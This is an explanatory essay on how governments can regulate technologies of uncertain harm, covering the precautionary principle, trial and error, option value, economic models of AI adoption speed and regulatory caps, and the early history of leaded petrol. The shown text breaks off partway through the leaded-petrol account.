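# Testing and evidence-gathering as a way to make policy under uncertainty, and the cost of waiting for harm

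## What can a regulator do about a harm that may never come?

Governments often have to set rules for a technology before anyone knows whether it does harm. The makers of a new crop, drug or computer program can describe its benefits in more detail than its critics can describe the damage it might do. Officials can hold the product back or allow it despite this uncertainty. They can also try to learn more by testing the product before it goes on sale or by watching its first users closely. Gathering evidence takes time, though, and in the meantime people may be harmed or go without something useful.

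Around 2000, European governments had to decide how to regulate genetically modified crops when nobody knew the risks precisely. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) uses these crops as one of his test cases in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Some people feared serious ecological harm and large risks to health. Others expected cheaper and healthier food, including "golden rice", a modified variety that might bring large benefits to poor countries.

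A government facing such a crop has four basic options. It can wait, letting farmers plant and stepping in only if damage appears. It can restrict the crop at once, as Britain did with a moratorium. It can require tests first and decide based on the results. Or it can permit limited use, such as on a few licensed farms, and monitor what happens. These options can overlap, since a trial plot in an open field is both a test and a small release. British protesters seem to have seen the trials as releases too, and they vandalised test sites so often that the government tried to conceal their locations.

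In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, technology governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that a government that waits to regulate has still made a policy decision, because the technology continues to shape society in the meantime.

How good each option looks depends on what officials know. Under *risk*, they know the possible outcomes and the odds. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a one per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, slightly less than the sure loss, yet most people prefer to lose the $20, which is roughly why they buy insurance. Under *uncertainty*, officials know what might go wrong but not how likely it is. When the United States considered cutting the arsenic limit in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, everyone agreed on the kind of harm, but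 estimates of the lives the change would save each year ran from five to 112. It would cost over $200 million a year, or from about $2 million to $40 million or more per life saved, so the rule could be a very good or a poor use of money.

Under *ignorance*, officials have not thought of the harmful outcome at all. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, officials feared passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour. They paid too little attention to the boilers, which could explode and were a much greater danger. The example is slightly impure, since neglecting a danger is not quite the same as failing to imagine it, but the practical result is similar. The officials would have learned nothing about boilers from even the most careful test for suffocation. A test can turn uncertainty into something closer to risk, but it helps against ignorance only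 if someone happens to measure the right thing.

Officials can leave a dangerous product alone, which is a *missed harm*, or restrict a safe one, which is a *false alarm*. A false alarm can harm consumers as well as the manufacturer. If golden rice is safe and nourishing, for example, a ban deprives the people who would have eaten it. Sunstein suggests that the harm from false alarms gets too little attention because of loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to mind losing something one has far more than missing out on a gain of the same size.

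Some rules apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, compulsory tests and bans. Others apply afterwards, through lawsuits, compensation and recalls. Acting afterwards avoids restricting products that turn out to be safe, but it works only if someone can trace the damage to its source, the maker can pay, and payment puts things right. The last condition fails when a harm is *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo it. For example, neither compensation nor a recall can bring back an extinct species. Adopting a technology can also be irreversible, which is one reason economists assign a value, called the *option value*, to keeping a choice open until more evidence is available.

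The British historian of science David Collingridge described this as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know about them while it can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it, and by the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the knowledge comes late because many effects appear only once people have put the technology into products, deployed it widely and fitted it into social and economic life. Control becomes harder for a related reason, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, as cars, roads and suburbs do, so altering one means altering the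 rest. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, calls the version of this problem that governments face over AI the "evidence dilemma".

Collingridge thought that if forecasts are unreliable, a society should favour technologies and decisions that it can easily correct later. A regulator can also gather useful evidence early, because the dilemma is a matter of degree. Regulators learn less from a trial on ten farms than from ten years of national planting, but they may learn enough to act before the whole food industry has reorganised around the crop.

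### Precaution

Governments and international bodies have more often used the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

This wording only removes one excuse for inaction. It doesn't tell a government which of the other responses to choose. Sunstein regards such weak versions as truisms, but useful ones, because industries sometimes demand proof of harm that no sensible government would wait for.

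A stronger version came from a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. It dropped Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible threats and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Under the still stricter declaration of a European conference called Seas at Risk, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. Sunstein borrows a scale of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. In the weakest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. In the second, regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology and the fourth prohibits the activity, in both cases unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

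Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is logical, though he also thinks it costs too much. Suppose the principle forbids any step that carries a possible risk to health or the environment until someone has shown the step to be safe. Restricting a technology and doing nothing are also steps. If every step carries a possible risk, the principle forbids them all and gives no guidance.

The argument depends on regulation commonly creating risks of its own, and most of Sunstein's examples support this claim. Some concern lost benefits, such as the "drug lag", in which long testing protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones for patients who need them. Others concern substitutes, such as the coal a country may burn if it gives up nuclear power. A strict arsenic limit can also make a local water system so expensive that it closes. The head of the US Environmental Protection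 Agency said in 2001 that this had already happened in some places, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. The clearest example is ground-level ozone. There is evidence that it damages health but also that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so a strong precautionary principle would require both regulating it strictly and not regulating it at all.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to tell people what to do because they apply it to whichever risk they happen to be looking at. They presume against a vivid or unfamiliar danger and overlook the dangers of the remedy. The record of governments fits this fairly well. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. It is hard to find a country that is more precautionary than another about every risk.

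The best reply is to keep the precautionary principle but raise the threshold for applying it. Sunstein's paralysis depends on a very low threshold, at which almost any plausible risk creates a presumption in favour of stringent controls. If the principle applies only to threats that are serious or irreversible and have some evidence behind them, the two sides of a decision will often no longer trigger it equally. The European Commission took roughly this approach in its 2000 guidance. It asked for a scientific evaluation before anyone invokes the principle, measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Sunstein calls the guidance generally quite sensible and sketches a scale of his own along the same lines. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling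 the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but accepting it means giving up the strong version. A regulator who weighs the evidence on both sides and matches the response to it is close to doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with extra weight on irreparable damage. The proponent still bears a burden of proof, but a smaller one. Sunstein remarks of the Wingspread text that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. A company cannot prove that a crop will never do harm, but it can run a specified feeding study and publish the result. A duty of that kind does not paralyse anyone, though the study takes months, and the drug lag shows that delay can also do harm.

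### Trial and error

Another tradition assumes that people will make mistakes and looks for ways to limit the harm and learn from them. The philosopher Karl Popper developed its best-known political form, which he called piecemeal social engineering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, reformers using this method pick a concrete evil such as unemployment, change one institution at a time, and keep adjusting it based on the effects. Popper contrasted this with utopian plans for remaking a whole society, which change so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

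In a 1940 lecture, reprinted by the blogger leontrolski (2022) in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, Popper partly agreed with the complaint that small experiments are unrealistic. He said an experiment in socialism in an isolated village would be of little value, because people want to know how things work under normal conditions. Researchers now call this a problem of external validity, or how far a result holds outside the test conditions. But Popper argued that a small reform can take place within ordinary society, as a new tax or a new kind of life insurance does. If such a plan goes wrong, he said, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult".

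Popper's case for small policy experiments assumes that their errors will be small and easy to correct. This is believable for an insurance scheme or an arbitration court, which a government can amend the following year. It is less obviously true of a product that spreads by itself or that users will not give up, because starting small doesn't guarantee that the error will stay small. Popper also assumed that the people in charge would hear about errors. He thought dictators made poor experimenters partly because their subjects are afraid to complain.

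In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) argued that governments should try out programmes, find out whether they work, and keep, change or drop them accordingly. He thought they mostly did not do this, because politicians promised success in advance and could not then risk discovering failure. He called such people trapped administrators. He proposed that they stake their reputation on the seriousness of the problem instead of on one solution, so that they could run Policy A for five years and move to Policy B if nothing had improved. To make the results interpretable, he suggested pilot projects assigned by lottery between matched areas, and staged introductions in random order, with the late starters serving as the comparison group.

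Campbell's main example shows how easily a government can misread its own results. In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and its governor ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and the governor claimed that the crackdown had saved 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3 per cent. Campbell set the two figures in a longer series and found that deaths had swung by similar amounts in years without any crackdown. Governments are also most likely to crack down after an exceptionally bad year, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever they do. Campbell still concluded that the policy had done some good, partly because deaths did not rise again in the following years of his series, but the governor's comparison could not have shown this. A regulator who permits a product and monitors it can make the same mistake.

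Campbell's approach is acceptable only if the public can tolerate five years of a bad policy and the government can then withdraw it. The approach also needs places the policy has not affected, for comparison. A harm that crosses borders, or a product that everyone adopts within months, can make that comparison unreliable.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky pushed the argument furthest and applied it to dangerous technologies. He contrasted trial and error with what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. He argued that small dangers are worth accepting because dealing with them teaches people to avoid or soften large ones, and that a society that forbids every trial because it might go badly never learns. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky used the term *resilience* for the capacity to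 recover from error and come out better for it, and held that it is usually a better strategy than trying to prevent harm in advance. In April 1979, within days of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), denying that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

His argument is still used in politics. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited *Searching for Safety* against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. The institute objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures (AEI, 2024).

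Resilience works only if a society can recover from its errors, and it works better when small errors come before large ones. It also matters who is harmed. After a bridge collapses, a country can rebuild it and learn to build better ones, but that does not help the people who were on it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm rather than rely on trial and error.

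That concession brings him closer to the Rio text than the tone of the debate suggests. Rio's principle applies to serious or irreversible damage, and the case for trial and error is strongest where errors are small and easy to correct. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of harm a given technology might cause. If Collingridge was right, people will often have to decide that before they have the evidence.

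## When does it pay to wait for information, and when to learn by use?

A government that has to decide before the evidence is in can still choose how much to commit. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how a government should decide on a project it cannot undo, such as damming a wild valley, when it expects to know more later. They found that officials who only compare average gains with average losses will approve such projects too readily.

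Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 10 in each of two periods. Left alone, the valley is worth 8 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 16 if a plant that grows there turns out to be medically useful, and 2 if not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 9. The reservoir is worth more than the valley on average in both periods, so a government that works with averages will build at once, for a total of 20.

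Now suppose that botanists will learn whether the plant is useful before the second period begins. A government that waits gets 8 in the first period. In the second, it builds and gets 10 if the plant is useless, or keeps the valley and gets 16 if the plant is useful, for an average of 13. The total is 21. Compared with building immediately, waiting gives up 2 in the first period and gains 3 in the second. That 3 is the option value of leaving the valley dry. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and Henry called the general result the irreversibility effect.

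The result requires both irreversibility and the prospect of new information. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, it would build at once, remove the dam if the plant proved useful, and end up with 23. If no new information were coming, waiting would bring only 18. The result doesn't depend on the government disliking risk, since in this example it cares only about averages.

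Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that a society should not always be more careful when scientists expect to learn more. They studied choices of degree, such as how much of a possibly harmful pollutant to emit now when it will build up over time. The prospect of better information makes it more valuable to keep emissions low. But it also means that people will respond better later, which makes the future less dangerous and may justify taking more risk today. Which effect is larger depends partly on people's attitude to risk. In one standard family of preferences, a single number measures how strongly people dislike risk, and when it exceeds one, the second effect favours less caution now. Economists often assume values above one.

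### Learning by doing

The botanists in the example can study the plant without anyone building a dam. New technologies are often different, because some of their effects appear only when people use them. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans built a small model to see how much this matters for AI. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he compares *learning by doing*, in which people discover harms by using the technology in the world, with *lab learning*, in which researchers can find them without wide use. He argues partly against the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his paper, the argument for a pause depends on learning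 about the harms during it.

The model has two periods. In each, a planner (a government that wants the best result for society) chooses how widely people use the technology, from x = 0 (no adoption) to x = 1 (full adoption). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b, so the planner would not keep a technology it knew to be harmful. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ, and values a gain in the second period at δ times the same gain in the first, with δ below one.

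Gans assumes that if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, x. A real harm has a 50% chance of being discovered at half adoption and is certain to be discovered at full adoption, while the planner learns nothing if no one adopts. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the probability of harm falls from its initial value, μ, to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

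In an example where the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 4 and δ is 0.9, a planner who cannot learn should adopt only if b exceeds the expected damage μd, so the probability of harm μ must be below 0.25. Gans calls a planner optimistic if μ is below this threshold and pessimistic if it is above.

For a pessimistic planner with μ = 0.3 who can withdraw the technology later, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. The planner then knows whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.7 it is safe and brings another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. With probability 0.3 it is harmful and the planner withdraws it. The total expected value is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43. So a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good should still adopt it everywhere at once, because a mistake would last only one period.

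For any values, full adoption of a reversible technology is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is at least zero when μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). Here that cutoff is about 0.39. In his January 2024 draft Gans prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the cutoff to 0.61. This is a slip in the algebra, since at μ = 0.5 the expression for the total already comes to −0.55. The slip does not change the direction of his result. The abstract of the journal version, Gans (2025), states the same conclusion as the draft, that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption and that the case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

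Small trials do badly in this model. If the planner at μ = 0.3 allows 10 per cent adoption, a real harm has only a one in ten chance of being detected. If no harm is detected, the probability of harm drops to about 0.28, which is still too high to go ahead. The planner stops in either case, so the trial was a waste. With these numbers, a trial is worth running only if it covers at least about 30 per cent of full adoption.

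Matters change if adoption is irreversible. Whatever share people adopt in the first period then stays in use in the second, even if the planner discovers that it is harmful. As long as a quiet first period would persuade the planner to expand, the total value is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what adoption is worth on average. The second part is the gain from learning, and it contains x(1 − x), the chance of discovering a harm multiplied by the share of the economy that the planner can still protect from it. A planner who adopts nothing learns nothing. A planner who adopts everything learns the truth when it is too late to use it. The gain from learning is therefore greatest at half adoption, and the planner goes above or below a half depending on whether adoption looks good on average:

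x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

At μ = 0.2 this gives an adoption level of 0.69. An optimistic planner who would otherwise adopt fully should therefore hold back about a third, which raises the total modestly, from 0.38 to 0.43. At μ = 0.3 no level of adoption is worthwhile, and even the best partial adoption loses about 0.07.

| Probability of harm | No learning possible | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
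|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Adopt fully (1.14) | Adopt fully (1.41) | Adopt fully (1.14) |
| 0.20 | Adopt fully (0.38) | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt 69% (0.43) |
| 0.27 | Do not adopt (0) | Adopt fully (0.58) | Adopt 45% (0.07) |
| 0.30 | Do not adopt (0) | Adopt fully (0.43) | Do not adopt (0) |
| 0.40 | Do not adopt (0) | Do not adopt (0) | Do not adopt (0) |

*The best first-period choice for b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, with its expected value over both periods in brackets.*

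The row for 0.27 is surprising because the planner is pessimistic and cannot undo a mistake, yet should still let almost half the economy adopt, because a quiet first period would give enough confidence to expand. This holds only from 0.25 to about 0.286. The 2024 draft puts the upper end at 0.33, but that is the highest value at which a quiet first period would justify expansion, not the highest at which the whole gamble is worth taking. The draft's printed formula for partial adoption is also wrong, giving 0.94 instead of 0.69 at μ = 0.2.

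### Learning in the lab

In Gans's version of lab learning, researchers have a fixed chance of finding a real harm in the first period, however many people use the technology. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a similar "beta test" that doesn't require wide adoption.

If adoption is reversible, the planner has no reason to adopt faster or slower because of the lab. An optimist adopts now and can withdraw the technology if the lab finds harm, while a pessimist waits for the lab's result. If adoption is irreversible, the situation is the same as in the valley. Suppose μ = 0.2 and the lab would catch half of all real harms. Adopting fully at once is worth 0.38 and waiting for the result is worth 0.45, so even the optimist should wait.

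Gans sums up the four cases by how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Some of these entries apply only in limited cases. "Faster" applies only to pessimists, because an optimist would fully adopt a reversible technology anyway. It also stops applying once the planner is pessimistic enough, as the worked example shows.

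The row a technology belongs in depends partly on the facts. Gans thinks lab learning suits drugs, building materials and other products that behave much the same in a test as in use, but suits AI less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. In schools, generative AI may demotivate pupils at first by making their work harder to assess, but give them personal tuition in the longer run, so an early test could make a useful technology look harmful. Popper raised the same problem, external validity, about his isolated village.

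Lab tests can be worth waiting for even if they miss some harms. With a reversible technology and μ = 0.3, waiting for the lab beats immediate full adoption if the lab would catch at least about three-quarters of real harms. Below that, the planner does better to learn by use. Gans says better lab learning would be valuable because it may be the cheapest way to learn.

The value of learning by use also depends on how closely someone monitors the early users. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments with AI, to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. This fits poorly with his model, in which a small trial's chance of finding a harm is no larger than its share of the market. The proposal makes more sense if a trial can reveal more than its size suggests. Suppose a well-monitored pilot covering 10 per cent of the economy would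 catch a real harm nine times in ten. At μ = 0.3, the pilot is worth about 0.53 if adoption is reversible, which is more than full adoption was worth. If adoption is irreversible, the pilot is still worth about 0.46, whereas ordinary use was worth nothing. In this example, good measurement is worth more than rapid adoption. The figures assume that a harm absent from the pilot would usually be absent elsewhere too, which is hard to ensure.

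Reversibility is also valuable, and governments can sometimes create it. The same planner at μ = 0.3 gets 0.43 from a reversible technology and nothing from an irreversible one, so reversibility is worth up to 0.43. Gans suggests supporting a variety of AI designs, because a regulator who discovers a harm needs an alternative to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped early choices of reactor and the industry then had trouble moving away from those designs. Governments can also reduce the damage in advance, for example through social security for displaced workers or tools against misinformation. These measures make learning by doing less harmful but also less necessary, since there is less damage left to avoid. Gans finds that the second effect dominates when the technology is reversible, so preparing for the harm weakens the case for rapid adoption.

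All of this assumes that a harm is unmistakable once it appears. A real regulator may withdraw a good product because of a scare that turns out to be baseless. It also assumes that the harm appears within the first period and that the government is then able and willing to act. If an industry has reorganised itself around the technology by then, as Collingridge feared, adoption is no longer reversible, even if it looked so at first.

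The size of the damage matters just as much. Learning by use is a poor plan when the first sign of harm is a disaster. If the damage d were 400 instead of 4, the planner should try a reversible technology only when the probability of harm is below about 0.5%.

### If time alone teaches

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by assuming that society learns as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Gans wrote partly in reply to an earlier draft of their paper.

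The new technology may carry a hidden disaster, which would come at a random date and cause damage in every sector then using the technology. Some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability μ that there is one to come. This probability falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives if there is one to come.

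The planner moves a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the current probability of disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage it would suffer. Sectors with little to lose therefore adopt it first. As years pass without a disaster, more dangerous sectors follow, slowly at first and then faster.

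Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough numbers for AI. They put the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. If there is a disaster, they expect it after 20 years on average. They assume that half of the sectors using the technology then cannot go back to the old one, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

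With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one from 20 per cent to about 8, and 40 years lower it to about 3. No sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. The two technologies start out equally good, so switching in the early years would bring little benefit.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption of a technology that improves faster starts earlier, because its advantage over the old one opens up sooner, but it then spreads more slowly through the dangerous sectors. Part of the reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as one might expect of a tool that people can misuse. Faster progress also shifts more of the benefit into the distant future, so a delay of a few years matters less.

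The 60-year figure is somewhat doubtful because a modest change in either the discount rate or the growth rate could change it a great deal. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, and in the faster case output grows at 3.8 per cent, so benefits a century away count almost as much as benefits today. They prove that adoption falls towards zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The paradox also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

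Their finding about private firms is probably more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early. In the case they illustrate, where the firm bears the square root of the social damage, full adoption at the lower growth rate comes about a dozen years too soon. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they might be the first to adopt AI when they should be the last.

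A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but a single tax on all sectors cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it in the rest. Regulators would need to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but not whether a disaster is coming.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that a disaster is equally likely to become apparent in a given year whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems fair for a security flaw that researchers can find by studying a system. It is much less convincing for the effect of AI tutors on a generation of pupils, yet AI in secondary schools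 is Acemoglu and Lensman's own example of a technology that may be impossible to withdraw.

A single country might come closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, since it can hold back and watch what happens to its neighbours. The country that waits gets lab learning from its neighbours' learning by doing, so this fails if every country waits. In their conclusion, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people may also learn from early adoption, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

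### When the company knows more than the regulator

In these models, the planner knows as much about the technology as anyone does, but in practice the company developing it usually learns about it first and may be more willing than the public to take the risk. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, asked what a regulator should do in that case.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer who learns privately while carrying out risky research and decides at each point whether to continue. The regulator can tax, subsidise or limit the research, but doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that does best in the worst case, across every way the developer might learn.

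The answer is surprisingly simple. The developer pays a fixed fee at the start, and then faces no further charge until it reaches a hard limit, which it may not cross. This resembles a *regulatory sandbox*, an arrangement that lets companies try out new products within set bounds without all the usual rules. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the same term for their ban on the most dangerous sectors, which is a rather different thing.)

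It makes sense for the regulator to leave the developer alone below the limit because the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator is. If the developer still wants to stop, it must have learned something bad enough that the regulator would want to stop too. A charge on each step would distort the developer's decision about whether to stop.

The hard limit guards against the opposite case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. The developer sees no accident for a while and becomes just confident enough to take another step, and then the same thing happens again. At each point, a regulator with the same information would have stopped. Under many rules without a hard limit, including a constant tax on each unit of research, the public's worst-case losses from this process have no upper bound. This danger is plausible when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic from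 a laboratory or a crash caused by a new financial product, because people can easily mistake a long quiet period for safety.

If the regulator also learns over time, the limit should change, but only in response to changes in the regulator's own beliefs. This makes expertise inside government valuable.

That model includes learning by doing but leaves out learning by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both. A company can learn by expanding the technology or by keeping it at its present scale and waiting. The two kinds of information may depend on each other, as when a side effect of wide use becomes visible only after several years. Both ways of learning have drawbacks, because expansion is irreversible and waiting postpones its benefits.

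They recommend an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, the regulator caps the technology's expansion at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows by then. The company may choose any level up to the cap without paying anything. The cap rises as use and time bring reassuring evidence, and the company may not expand further when the evidence is bad.

In Gans's irreversible case with μ = 0.2, the planner did best by allowing 69 per cent adoption in the first period, then full adoption if no harm appeared and no further expansion if harm did appear. A regulator could turn this plan into a simple adaptive speed limit by announcing it as a ceiling on adoption.

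Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under such a cap society does at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology directly, whatever the company learns in private. The cap stops the company from going faster than the regulator would. If the company chooses to go slower, it gives up gains today for the chance to stop later, and the public benefits from that caution even more than the company does.

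They also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to rewrite halfway through. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may slow down or speed up to influence them. The proof of this second result assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

The guarantee depends on the company being at least as well informed as the regulator and more willing to take risks, either because it bears less of the harm or because it keeps more of the gains. A cap doesn't help when a company is too cautious, such as one that shelves a useful product for fear of lawsuits. A cap may also do harm if the technology is easy to withdraw. In the reversible example at μ = 0.3, the planner wanted full adoption at once, and a low cap would have eliminated most of the value of learning.

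The regulator also needs a starting estimate of the danger to set the cap, so it must still act under uncertainty. A poor estimate will lead to a poor cap, and the guarantee is only that society will do no worse than under that regulator's direct control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. For AI, it is also unclear what the cap should measure. They allow it to apply to either development or deployment, but a company can train a much more powerful system without gaining users, or gain millions of users for a system it has already built. The cap also changes only in response to evidence that reaches the regulator, and a company that wants a higher cap has much more reason to share reassuring test results than worrying ones.

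## What have acting too late and acting too early cost?

Any rule about a possible harm rests on a judgement of how likely the harm must be to justify the cost of preventing it. The simplest way to make that judgement is to compare the cost of acting with the average loss from doing nothing. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p. A government that acts pays C for certain, while one that does nothing loses pH on average, so the measure is justified when p exceeds C/H. Gans's planner followed the same rule when nobody could learn anything.

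Suppose a sweetener may cause cancer, and the harm will come to £100 million if it does. A ban would prevent all of the harm but cost consumers and manufacturers £60 million, so it is better than doing nothing only if the harm is more than 60 per cent likely. A warning label would cost £2 million and put off a quarter of users, preventing £25 million of harm, so it is better than doing nothing if the harm is more than 2/25, or 8 per cent, likely. Officials who put the probability at 10 per cent therefore have enough evidence for a label but far too little for a ban. At 65 per cent, both measures are better than doing nothing, but the label has an expected gain of about £14 million, against £5 million for the ban. The ban has the larger expected gain only above about 77 per cent, because it costs £58 million more than the label and prevents at most £75 million more harm.

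C must include the benefits people lose as well as the money they spend, and H must include only the harm that the measure would prevent. The rule leaves out option value, the value of keeping choices open. Counting it would raise the threshold for acting when officials can't reverse the measure and lower it when the harm can't be undone.

Similar reasoning applies to believing a scientific claim. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one always risk being wrong, which philosophers call *inductive risk*. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence to demand depends on how bad an error would be, so people should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses,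 since they can report a probability and let officials decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that it is the right number.

Heather Douglas illustrated this in 2000 with studies of the pollutant dioxin. Over a dozen years, three groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling every doubtful growth a cancer leads to more false alarms, while calling them all benign leads to more missed harms. Pathologists therefore have to choose which error to risk before anyone has a probability to report. The European Environment Agency, in *More or less precaution?*, criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Waiting is reasonable where a false discovery mostly wastes other researchers'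 time, but that doesn't make it reasonable for a suspected poison.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful and economical cars. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In slides published by CCCEP (2015), a British climate economics research centre, David Gee quotes Benjamin Franklin's complaint that by his time people had known of lead's ill effects for at least 60 years and done little about them.

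In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious, and five of them died. According to Gee, about 15 production workers ended up in straitjackets that year. New York City and a few other places banned the fuel. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell it, suspended sales in May 1925.

The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington that month. The deaths had shown that the concentrated additive could kill people who handled it, but not whether exhaust fumes would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the fumes would cause lead poisoning so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the industry, replied that nobody should give up something so valuable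 because of opinions. He promised that the companies would stop selling it if anyone could show an actual danger. This put the whole burden of proof on the critics, the reverse of what the Wingspread group would ask for in 1998.

Cumming appointed a committee of scientists, who had about seven months. They examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, only some of whom had worked with leaded petrol. They found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel, and in January 1926 they reported no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that wider use or longer experience might reveal slower diseases, and they asked for more research at public expense, which Congress did not fund. For about 40 years the industry, which had reason to keep the question open, financed most of the research, and Kehoe did much of it.

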